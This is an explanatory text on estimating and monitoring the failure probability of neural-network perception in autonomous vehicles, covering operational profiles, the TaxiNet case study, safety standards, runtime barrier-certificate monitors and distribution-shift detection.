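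4. Add up the products: θ = Σ qᵢeᵢ.

Every qᵢ and eᵢ is an estimate with its own variance. If their errors are all independent, the variance of the total is

Var(θ) = Σ [ eᵢ² Var(qᵢ) + qᵢ² Var(eᵢ) + Var(qᵢ) Var(eᵢ) ]

Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate gives an approximate upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

### The same classifier under two profiles

Suppose an underwater vehicle has to recognise pipes and cables, and only three cells matter: clear water, murky water and glare from its own lamp. The classifier's error rates stay the same in both halves of this table:

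| Cell | Error rate | Share at site A | Product | Share at site B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 | 60% | 0.0006 |
| Murky water | 0.01 | 9% | 0.0009 | 30% | 0.0030 |
| Lamp glare | 0.1 | 1% | 0.0010 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | 0.0028 | | 0.0136 |

Moving the vehicle from site A to site B makes its classifier wrong almost five times as often.

Most of the uncertainty can also come from the profile. Suppose engineers test 10,000 images in each cell and know the shares at site A with standard errors of 2, 2 and 0.5 percentage points. The upper bound on θ is then 0.0040. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the shares, so even an unlimited number of test images would lower the bound only to 0.0039. To lower it further, the engineers need to estimate more precisely how often the lamp causes glare.

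### Why the result is a probability of failure on demand

For the input X on a randomly chosen demand, v(X) is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore the probability of a wrong answer, and splitting that average by cell gives the sum from step 4:

P(failure on demand) = E[v(X)] = ∫ v(x) D(x) dx = Σ P(X in cell i) × P(v(X) = 1 given X in cell i) = Σ qᵢeᵢ

The expected error is therefore the probability of failure on demand if D is the operational profile, each demand consists of one input, and every wrong answer counts as a failure. If only some errors are dangerous, v should count only those. For example, Dong and colleagues note that reading a red traffic light as green is dangerous, while reading green as red only causes a delay.

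It also follows that a plain test on inputs drawn from the profile estimates the same number. This allows a check on the results for three artificial data sets, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Data set | Error rate on test points | Estimate from cells | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data, 62,500 cells | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
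| Dense data, 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

If the test points follow the profile, the two estimates should differ only by chance, but for the sparse data they differ by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap in the main example as a sign that the network is robust. A more likely reason is that the method labels each cell without data with the network's own majority answer and treats that label as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right. The gap is widest where the data are sparsest, which fits this explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their labelling assumption fails in regions where the network does very badly.

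The upper bounds are also suspiciously close to the estimates. Each matches its estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance. With the square root, the bound for the main example would be 0.88%. Perhaps the column labelled variance contains standard deviations, but the bounds would probably still be too low because the errors are not independent. The density estimate for the main example smooths the data over a distance 50 times the width of a cell, so one error affects thousands of neighbouring cells in the same direction.

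### Building the profile before deployment

Engineers usually start estimating the operational profile from logged data, which may come from an earlier product, a trial or a vehicle with a human operator. The logs don't need labels, because the profile describes only which inputs occur and how often. Training data are a poor substitute, since developers often collect similar numbers of examples for each class so that the classifier learns them all.

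To turn logged points into a distribution, Dong and colleagues use kernel density estimation. It places a small bump, such as a bell curve, on each of the n logged points and averages them. For a single input variable, the estimated density at x is

D̂(x) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((x − xⱼ)/h)

where K is the shape of the bump and h its width. If h is too small, the estimate has gaps between the logged points. If it is too large, it blurs real differences.

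For situations too rare to appear in the logs, engineers can list scenarios and assign each a frequency, for example from weather records or accident statistics. They can then generate images of these scenarios with simulators or generative models.

Experts can also reweight logged data to match the planned use. If 2% of logged missions took place at night and the operator plans 20%, each night mission receives a weight of 10 and each day mission a weight of about 0.82. But if the log contains 1,000 missions, it still provides evidence from only 20 night missions about what the vehicle sees in the dark.

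Experts can sometimes defend a limit on a condition's share of encounters instead of stating an exact figure. Suppose the classifier at site A may fail on at most 0.5% of demands, and any extra glare replaces clear water. The classifier meets this requirement as long as glare accounts for at most 3.2% of encounters, so an expert has to defend only that limit. Conservative Bayesian inference also needs only modest input from experts, and Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell estimates could supply the prior knowledge it requires.

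### Checking what the profile leaves out

The operational domain lists the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, and the profile adds how often each occurs. To check coverage, engineers can divide each condition into levels and count the logged examples for every combination. Five levels each of visibility, lighting and distance give 125 combinations. If a combination has no examples, engineers can collect data for it, show that it cannot occur, or remove it from the permitted domain.

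The logged data can also show roughly how much of the profile is missing. Alan Turing devised a rule for this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next input falls in a cell without data is roughly the number of cells with exactly one data point, divided by the total number of data points. If 40 of 10,000 logged encounters are alone in their cell, about 0.4% of future encounters will fall in cells that the log does not cover.

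Conditions missing from the log limit what engineers can claim. If a condition never appears in 3,000 independent encounters, its true share could still be 0.1%, by the zero-failure formula. If the classifier always fails in that condition, a share of that size adds 0.001 to θ. A claim that θ is at most 10⁻⁴ therefore requires about 30,000 logged encounters, or a reason to believe that the classifier works in unrecorded conditions. Engineers can repeat these checks once the vehicle is in service.

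### Why density estimation is weak for images

Kernel density estimation needs far more data as the number of inputs grows. Under standard smoothness assumptions, halving its typical error with d inputs takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as much data. That is 8 times as much data for two inputs, 64 times for eight and 1,024 times for 16. Each image from the underwater vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 inputs.

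Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode an image as a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They use eight numbers for each underwater image and estimate the probability density of those numbers. This makes the calculation feasible but adds two sources of error. The reconstructed images have blurred backgrounds, so the eight numbers may leave out the silt or glare that confuses the classifier. The density over the compressed numbers also differs from the probability of a region of pixels, because the decoder stretches some parts of the compressed space more than others.

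There are also too many cells to test, so Dong and colleagues build a small region around each image in the data set, choose some of these regions at random, and weight each one's error rate by its estimated density. If the data already follow the profile, this weighting counts the profile twice. Suppose 90 of 100 images show clear water and 10 show murky water, each condition forms one cell, and the classifier is wrong on 10% of murky images and no others. Its true error rate is 1%. The method gives each clear region a weight of 0.9 and each murky one 0.1, so its estimate is 0.12%. The weights would be right if the regions covered the input space evenly. The researchers accept that building the list of regions from data can introduce bias.

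The results for two standard image sets show how far the estimates can be from ordinary test errors:

| Network | Error rate on test images | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training uses images that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. For the ordinary MNIST network, the average over equally weighted regions is above the test error, so the density weights lower that average by a factor of about 50 or more. Double counting could explain at least part of this. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is high because the method adds random noise to every pixel. The adversarially trained network handles this noise better but makes nearly twice as many errors on the original images. Which network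 is more reliable depends on whether real cameras produce such noise, as the method assumes.

### Results for the two vehicles

The underwater vehicle is a simulated BlueROV2, a small commercial robot. It follows a route through a tank, recognises six kinds of object, such as a pipe and a gas canister, and returns to a docking cage. The ground vehicle is a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Both use YOLOv3, an object detector. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, changed as follows on test images:

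| Vehicle | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, six objects | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Ground, five signs | 98.8% | 80.1% |

Dong and colleagues show the estimated misclassification probabilities only as curves. Adversarial training lowered the estimate for the underwater vehicle. Based on the ground vehicle's results, however, they warn that such training can make a classifier less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much. The detector's precision on one-way signs, for example, fell from 99.0% to 52.0%.

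Neither case compares the estimates with a long record of actual use. In a separate test on a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, the method's results agreed with those from 100,000 plain Monte Carlo samples. This agreement is evidence that the sampling works, but it does not test whether the assumed profile is right.

### Dividing a tolerable hazard rate

Engineers decide how reliable a classifier must be by starting with the accident they want to prevent. Dong and colleagues first carry out a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through the data passing between components and ask what happens if a value is wrong, late or missing. If the underwater vehicle misclassifies an object, it can navigate erratically and collide with the equipment it is inspecting.

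The engineers then draw a fault tree, which connects each accident to its possible causes. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce an accident, the accident's rate is roughly the sum of their rates. If two independent causes must occur together, the accident's probability is the product of their probabilities.

Suppose an operator accepts that the vehicle comes too close to a pipeline once in 10,000 hours on average. The engineers could divide this rate as follows:

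| Cause | Permitted rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Thruster fault | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Navigation error | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Misclassified object that a sonar check also misses | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 10⁻⁴ |

If the vehicle meets five objects an hour and the sonar check fails once in 100 uses, the classifier can be wrong on at most one object in 1,000 to keep the vehicle within 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour (5 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵). Without sonar, the limit would be one in 100,000. The sonar reduces the number of objects needed for a failure-free test from about 300,000 to 3,000.

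This saving depends on the sonar and the classifier failing independently. If silt that hides an object from the camera also weakens the sonar echo, the sonar might fail in a fifth of the cases where the classifier is wrong. The classifier would then have to be wrong on no more than one object in 20,000, and the test would require 60,000 objects. The engineers might prefer to improve the sonar, or to keep the vehicle further away whenever the classifier is uncertain.

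The tolerable rate at the top of the tree is a policy choice. British practice requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, while French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues suggest basing the rate on the safety record of human divers and remote operators. Such data are scarce, and the researchers urge the industry to collect them.

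### Why 30 frames a second are not 30 trials

A camera gives the classifier many chances to recognise the same object. If the classifier misses an object in 1% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the object in all 30 frames of one second is 10⁻⁶⁰. A designer who believed this figure would conclude that perception errors never matter.

In practice, a classifier that misses an object in one frame tends to miss it in the next. Suppose the probability of another miss after a miss is 0.95, while the overall miss rate is still 1%. The chance of 30 misses in a row is then 0.01 × 0.95²⁹, or about 0.23%. At 30 frames per second, the classifier would miss about one object in 440 for a full second.

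With this pattern of errors, an hour of video (108,000 frames) measures the miss rate only about as precisely as 2,800 independent images would.

Treating every frame as a demand also distorts the allocation. If every wrong frame counted as a hazard, a limit of 10⁻⁵ hazards an hour would permit about one wrong frame in ten billion, although a vehicle can usually tolerate a brief error. Dong and colleagues count only the first frame in which each object appears, which leaves out what happens afterwards. They list the object's position, the timing of its detection and its tracking over later frames as separate functions that need their own reliability measures. They develop the argument only for classification.

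### A vision network in the loop: TaxiNet

A fault tree does not show how errors build up as a vehicle moves. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models this build-up for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line.

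The researchers ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and sorted its answers into five positions and three headings. The position was right for 62.4% of the images and the heading for 70.0%. For headings, the error rates were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

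They then replaced the camera and network with these probabilities. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading, a simple controller steers left, right or straight ahead, and the aircraft moves. This is a Markov chain, and a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees from it. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the model uses only the network's error rates.

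Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the results, but they also published the model, from which the figures below are calculated. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and makes three control decisions:

| Event | Network alone | With a check on each image |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.76% |

With the network alone, more than 99% of the risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence. The controller wrongly turns right, most often because the network reads a straight heading as left, and then twice steers straight ahead instead of correcting. The probabilities of these decisions are 26.6%, 19.9% and 17.2%, which multiply to 0.91%. The same sequence to the left is much rarer because the network nearly always recognises a left heading. The network's overall accuracy of 70% does not show which errors lead to most of the risk.

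The multiplication assumes that each image is an independent random draw. If the same low sun caused all three errors, the probability of the sequence could be as high as 17.2%. The calculation also treats errors in position and heading as independent and assumes the images represent the conditions in use.

The image check depends on a similar assumption. It looks for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied errors on other images, and rejects 17.9% of the images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten in a row it stops the aircraft. If the pictures were independent, the chance of this at a given step would be about three in 100 million. If each rejection made the next one 90% likely, the chance would be about 7%, and the aircraft would keep stopping.

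The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of an unsafe state. They used a second program, FACT, which finds an interval for each error rate and then the lowest and highest probabilities that these intervals allow. FACT was so slow that it could analyze only three control decisions within two hours. Three is the fewest after which the modeled aircraft can leave the taxiway. PRISM, which did not calculate intervals, analyzed 29 decisions in under a tenth of a second.

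To save time, the researchers also left out errors that never appeared in the data. For example, the network never mistook an aircraft on the far left of the taxiway for one to the right of the centre line, but only 398 images showed an aircraft on the far left, so the true error rate could be up to about 0.75%. This error can make the controller steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The researchers could calculate results with and without unseen errors in only one case, which concerned heading, and leaving them out made very little difference there.

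*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each observed combination of true and estimated state. It divides the permitted probability of error among the possible estimates so that the intervals hold simultaneously. The TaxiNet network classified a left heading as straight in 91 of 2,101 images. With three possible headings and 95% confidence overall, the interval for this error rate runs from about 3.3% to 5.5%. The paper then uses the intervals in a model where each probability can take any value within its interval.

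### What standards and regulators ask for

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sets numerical limits for the four safety integrity levels. It has separate scales for functions that a system needs at most once a year and for those it needs more often:

| Integrity level | Rare use: probability of failure on demand | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
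|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The underwater vehicle in the example meets five objects an hour, so the hourly scale applies. Even with the sonar check, it has 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is too many for level 1, although a classifier that is wrong on one object in 1,000 might seem to reach level 2.

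For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components, managing their data and arguing that the result is safe enough. It builds on the earlier standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system performs inadequately. A misread traffic sign usually falls under ISO 21448.

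The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with the company Daedalean on *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), whose main example is a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The study proposed a W-shaped development process, which extends the usual sequence of design and testing with steps for managing data, training the network and verifying what it has learned.

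EASA is still developing its rules for AI. In November 2025, it published a notice proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its technical guidance, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

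In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions an authority might ask a developer, including where the operational domain ends, whether the data represent it, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. The developer should also explain how the evidence supports the aircraft's safety assessment and how the developer will detect changes in the data after deployment. The effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily the operation relies on the system.

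None of these questions sets a failure probability for the network or prescribes a way to calculate one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA also leaves developers to choose their tools and processes. A developer could therefore submit an analysis like the one for TaxiNet, but would have to convince the authority that the images used represent the taxiways, weather and light the aircraft will encounter.

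## Checking that deployed inputs match the assumed distribution

A bound on the violation probability may no longer hold after a distribution shift, when inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from the one used for verification. The National Academies list three common causes: the data missed part of the operational domain, the data came from a simulator, or cases that were rare in the data became common in use. The third can happen when a hospital for military veterans starts using an imaging system trained on patients of a university hospital.

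### What a barrier certificate guarantees

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, follow a controller into operation after engineers have verified it with a barrier certificate. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system, such as the position and speed of a robot arm. It must meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
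- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

Under these conditions, a run that starts in state x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). Suppose B(x₀) is 0.01. If 2% of runs became unsafe and ended there, the average of B would be at least 0.02. But the third condition keeps the average at or below its starting value of 0.01, so at most 1% of runs can become unsafe.

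Engineers can build the first two conditions into the formula for B. The third depends on how the system moves and what disturbs it. If a neural network learned B from data, the third condition may fail in states missing from the data or stop holding when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues test this condition during operation.

### Betting against the certificate

The monitor calculates B from the system's state at every step and needs no model of how the system moves. It works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that B will rise:

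1. It chooses a stake λ, using only the changes in B so far.
2. It measures the next change in B, called δ.
3. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λδ.
4. It sounds the alarm if its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

The stake never exceeds 1/B, so the wealth cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, and no choice of stakes can make a profit on average.

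With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. Suppose the certificate is valid and the gambler stops at 20. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, the average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, the starting wealth, which is impossible in a game with no average profit. This result, called Ville's inequality, keeps the false-alarm probability over the whole run at or below 5%, even if an engineer checks the monitor after every step. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

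Repeating an ordinary test raises the probability of a false alarm. An engineer who ran a test at the 5% significance level on fresh data every hour would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm a day, even if nothing had changed. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, avoid this problem by setting one threshold in advance from complete earlier runs. This requires the new runs to follow the same distribution as the old ones.

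The 5% applies to each run, because the monitor restarts with one coin every time. Over 1,000 runs with a valid certificate, it could give 50 false alarms on average. The engineer could keep the probability of even one false alarm across those runs below 5% by raising the threshold to 20,000, but the monitor would then take longer to detect real problems.

The choice of stake affects how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate. With the simplest stake, 1/B, the wealth always equals B divided by its starting value. Suppose B falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and a fault then raises it to 0.4. The wealth is only 2, so the alarm does not sound. Cao and colleagues use an adaptive stake that drops to zero when B has recently been falling. If betting resumes when B is at its lowest, the wealth reaches 20 and the alarm sounds.

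### How the monitor performed

The researchers compared the two stakes on simulated systems, with α = 5%, 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. The table shows the highest alarm rate for any starting state and the share of starting states with an alarm rate above 5%:

| System and certificate | Highest rate, simple stake | Highest rate, adaptive stake | States above 5%, simple stake | States above 5%, adaptive stake |
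|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| System 2, valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| System 2 with a new disturbance, invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| System 3, invalid from the start | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

False alarms stayed within the limit, and the monitor detected invalid certificates from many more starting states with the adaptive stake. The adaptive monitor raised an alarm in only about 47% of runs with an invalid certificate under the researchers' default setting, which requires stronger evidence early in a run. A single run without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is valid.

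An alarm also does not mean that the system is in danger. In System 2, no run left the safe set after the disturbance began, although 47% triggered an alarm. Conversely, a system can approach an unsafe state without triggering an alarm if B behaves as the certificate permits.

Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotating every movement command by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When each alarm from the monitor triggered a protective stop, that number fell to 19. In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

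For this test, the researchers lowered the threshold early in each run, which gave faster alarms but raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. After they used the recorded runs to correct the network's commands, it left in one run and completed 101 tasks, up from 12. They tested the correction on the same six faults, so the result does not show how the arm would perform with a new one.

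### Four other checks

The monitor needs a barrier certificate and the system's full state, and engineers have neither for a camera network on its own. They can use four other kinds of check:

| Check | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | A batch of new inputs with the test inputs | A change that affects many inputs | Rare new inputs |
| Exchangeability test | Each new score with earlier ones | A change over time, often soon after it begins | A change that does not affect the scores |
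| Error tracking | Answers with the correct ones | A higher error rate, whatever its cause | Errors that nobody labels |
| Novelty or domain detector | One input with familiar inputs or permitted conditions | A single unusual input | A new object that the network represents like a known one |

**Two-sample tests.** The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature, such as brightness, and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the old and new data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that adds noise to a share of the inputs and applies this test to each feature. The typical result became significant at 50 inputs when all were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when a tenth were. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all features at once, needed 1,000 inputs even when every input was noisy.

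Detecting a change that affects few inputs requires a far larger sample. With a large reference set and N new inputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reports a change at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√N. A condition that affects a share s of inputs can widen the gap by at most s, so detection typically needs at least 1.85/s² inputs, which is 18,500 for a share of 1% and 1.85 million for 0.1%. Larger batches also delay detection. A satellite that sends one image a minute takes about a week to send 10,000. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trade-off between detection rate and delay when it varied the batch size.

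Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features occur together. Suppose rain fell equally often by day and night in the test data but now falls only at night. If rain and darkness are each as common overall as before, neither test will detect a difference.

No test on inputs alone can detect concept drift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. For example, when a car's brakes wear out, its camera images look the same, but the safe following distance is longer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes concept drift from covariate shift, in which only the inputs change.

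**Exchangeability tests.** A conformal test martingale applies the betting method to one input at a time. *WATCH* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a program ranks each new score among earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value, as the flight monitor does. If the inputs are exchangeable, all p-values are equally likely.

Suppose the program triples its wealth when the p-value is 0.1 or less and multiplies it by 7/9 otherwise. This is a fair bet, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If a shift makes such low p-values occur 30% of the time, the wealth grows by about 17% per input and typically passes 100 after about 30 inputs. But if 100 normal inputs come before the shift, the wealth shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting value, and recovering adds about 75 inputs to the delay. Practical versions therefore adapt their bets or restart.

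The bets can depend on earlier p-values but not on the full data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a fair bet using the full data could never gain anything, so the test would have no power. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the case where the component keeps learning during operation. Because the component produces the scores that the test checks, its learning can break exchangeability even if the outside world has not changed.

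**Error tracking.** Many shifts are harmless and don't warrant an alarm, so *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. The test requires correct answers to compare with the model's predictions, and these are sometimes easy to get. For example, the National Academies note that a car can check within a few seconds whether it correctly predicted how others would move.

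Suppose the verified error rate is 1% and the true rate doubles to 2%. The best bet doubles the wealth after each error and reduces it by about 1% after each correct answer. Reaching a wealth of 20 typically takes about 770 labelled inputs. If the rate doubles from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, it takes about 78,000 inputs.

When labels are missing, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate which of the deployed model's answers are wrong. The shift can also make these estimates less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead detects failures from disagreement between models that all fit the training data. The paper proves that this test has little power when a harmful shift does not increase the disagreement.

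**Novelty and domain detectors.** A novelty detector tests each input separately, while the other three checks look for a pattern over many inputs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several such detectors on agents trained by trial and error. With the threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, the best detector gave false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that random guessing would give false alarms on 95% of them. If one step in 1,000 is abnormal, fewer than 1% of the best detector's alarms are real. On a controller that makes ten decisions a second, it would give more than one false alarm a second.

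The National Academies explain that some new objects escape detection because a network learns only the features that help with its training task. If a new object differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it like a known object. For example, a network that tells lorries from cars by their height might not represent a steel beam sticking out behind a lorry.

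A domain detector checks whether the system is still within its permitted conditions. For a car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, the detector could combine satellite positioning with measurements of light and fog. Engineers can test it more easily than a novelty detector, because they can drive at night or in fog to collect examples. But if it uses a learned component, that component's errors can let the car drive itself outside its permitted conditions.

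### How much a shift can add to the risk

Engineers can also build an allowance for shift into the guarantee. Let D be the distribution used for verification and D′ the one met in use, with violation probabilities θ and θ′. The total-variation distance ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of inputs. The violating inputs are one such set, so

θ′ ≤ θ + ρ

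With ρ = 0.01, a verified failure probability of 10⁻⁴ becomes a bound of 0.0101, or about 10⁻², because the shift could have replaced 1% of harmless inputs with inputs that cause failures.

A second kind of limit is a cap Λ on the density ratio, so that no input is more than Λ times as likely under D′ as under D. Then

θ′ = ∫ v(x) [D′(x)/D(x)] D(x) dx ≤ Λθ

With Λ = 5, a verified risk bound of 10⁻⁴ becomes 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is much tighter than the first bound, but the cap assumes that deployment never includes inputs that D could not produce.

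The second bound is much tighter than the first for the underwater classifier that moved from site A to site B. Its error rate was 0.0028 at site A. Murky water became more common by 21 percentage points and lamp glare by 9, so ρ is 0.30 and the first bound is about 0.30. Glare has the largest ratio, 10, so the second bound is 10 × 0.0028 = 0.028. The true error rate at site B was 0.0136.

Engineers cannot determine ρ or Λ from data without further assumptions. A two-sample test can show that ρ is at least a certain size, but a finite sample of camera images cannot show that ρ is below 10⁻⁴, because the sample may omit rare images. The National Academies list it as an open question whether engineers can limit the degree of shift in advance by analysing the task.

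### Recalibrating for a known or limited shift

If engineers know the density ratio, they can use it to reweight the old test data, as in importance sampling. But most errors at site B come from glare, which appears in only about ten of the 1,000 images from site A. Reweighting those 1,000 images therefore estimates the error rate at site B only as precisely as testing on about 120 images from site B would. The same weights can correct a conformal threshold, as long as each input has the same correct answer at both sites.

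Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on how far the deployed distribution shifts from the calibration distribution. If the total-variation distance between the two is at most 3 percentage points, an alarm calibrated to miss 7% of failures will miss at most 10% in deployment. If the limit is instead that each score can change by at most M, the engineer can move the threshold by M. This adjustment resembles the allowance for path differences in the racing-car study.

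Developers can avoid assumptions about the shift if they have a small set of labelled inputs from the new distribution. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) divides these inputs into two parts. The first is used to train an audit model that predicts when the old classifier will be wrong, and the second to calibrate prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The audit model makes the sets larger where the classifier is unreliable.

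The method guarantees the chosen rate on average because the calibration data come from the new distribution, but another shift would require new labels. One version also gives a guarantee for the inputs on which the classifier is truly unreliable, but this guarantee weakens if the audit model misidentifies them. For example, if these inputs make up 20% of all inputs and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, a 90% guarantee falls to 79%.

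Pseudo-calibration uses new inputs without labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, treat the classifier's own answers as correct and calibrate on those. Its favourite answer always has the lowest error score, so the threshold tends to be too low. Their improved version replaces uncertain answers with random ones, which raises the threshold. The table shows how often the prediction sets contained the correct answer, with a target of 80%:

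| Image set and noise level | Old labels | Classifier's answers | Improved version | New correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 75.9% | 70.0% | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |

The basic method guarantees 80% minus the classifier's original loss and a term for the size of the shift, so its guarantee can drop to zero. The improved version uses new labels to restore the 80%, and it works fairly well until the noise becomes severe. On the noisiest MNIST images, the guarantee still holds, but the average prediction set contains 5.5 of the ten digits, which is of little use to a controller.

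### When a new policy changes the data

A controller can also cause a distribution shift. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians move around a cautious car and use the data to justify a smaller safety margin. The car then drives faster and closer to them, so pedestrians behave differently, and the recordings no longer represent what the car will meet.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, approach this in stages:

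1. Start with a margin large enough to be safe.
2. Drive with it and record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths.
3. Calculate the margin that these recordings support.
4. Add an allowance for how much the planned change could affect pedestrians.
5. Update the car's policy and repeat.

Suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 metres and the recordings support a margin of 1.2 metres. If each metre taken off the margin can change a pedestrian's path by at most half a metre, the next margin r must satisfy r = 1.2 + 0.5 × (2 − r), which gives 1.47 metres. If new recordings still support 1.2 metres, the margin after that is 1.29 metres.

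The allowance assumes that a small change in driving causes a limited change in the pedestrian's path. A person deciding whether to cross may break this assumption, because a slightly slower car could make them step out instead of waiting. The method also requires many runs at each stage. Under its formula, showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5% takes at least 600 runs, and lowering that limit to 10⁻⁴ takes about 150 million.

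In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) instead use the exact rank calculation, which needs only 59 runs for the 5% case. They apply the method to teams of robots whose errors depend on one another, and count each mission, rather than each robot, as one sample.

### What engineers cannot check in advance

Suppose one deployed input in 1,000 is of a kind that never appeared in the test data. By the zero-failure formula, it takes about 3,000 independent inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A monitor cannot detect this kind of input until one arrives, and the first one may cause harm.

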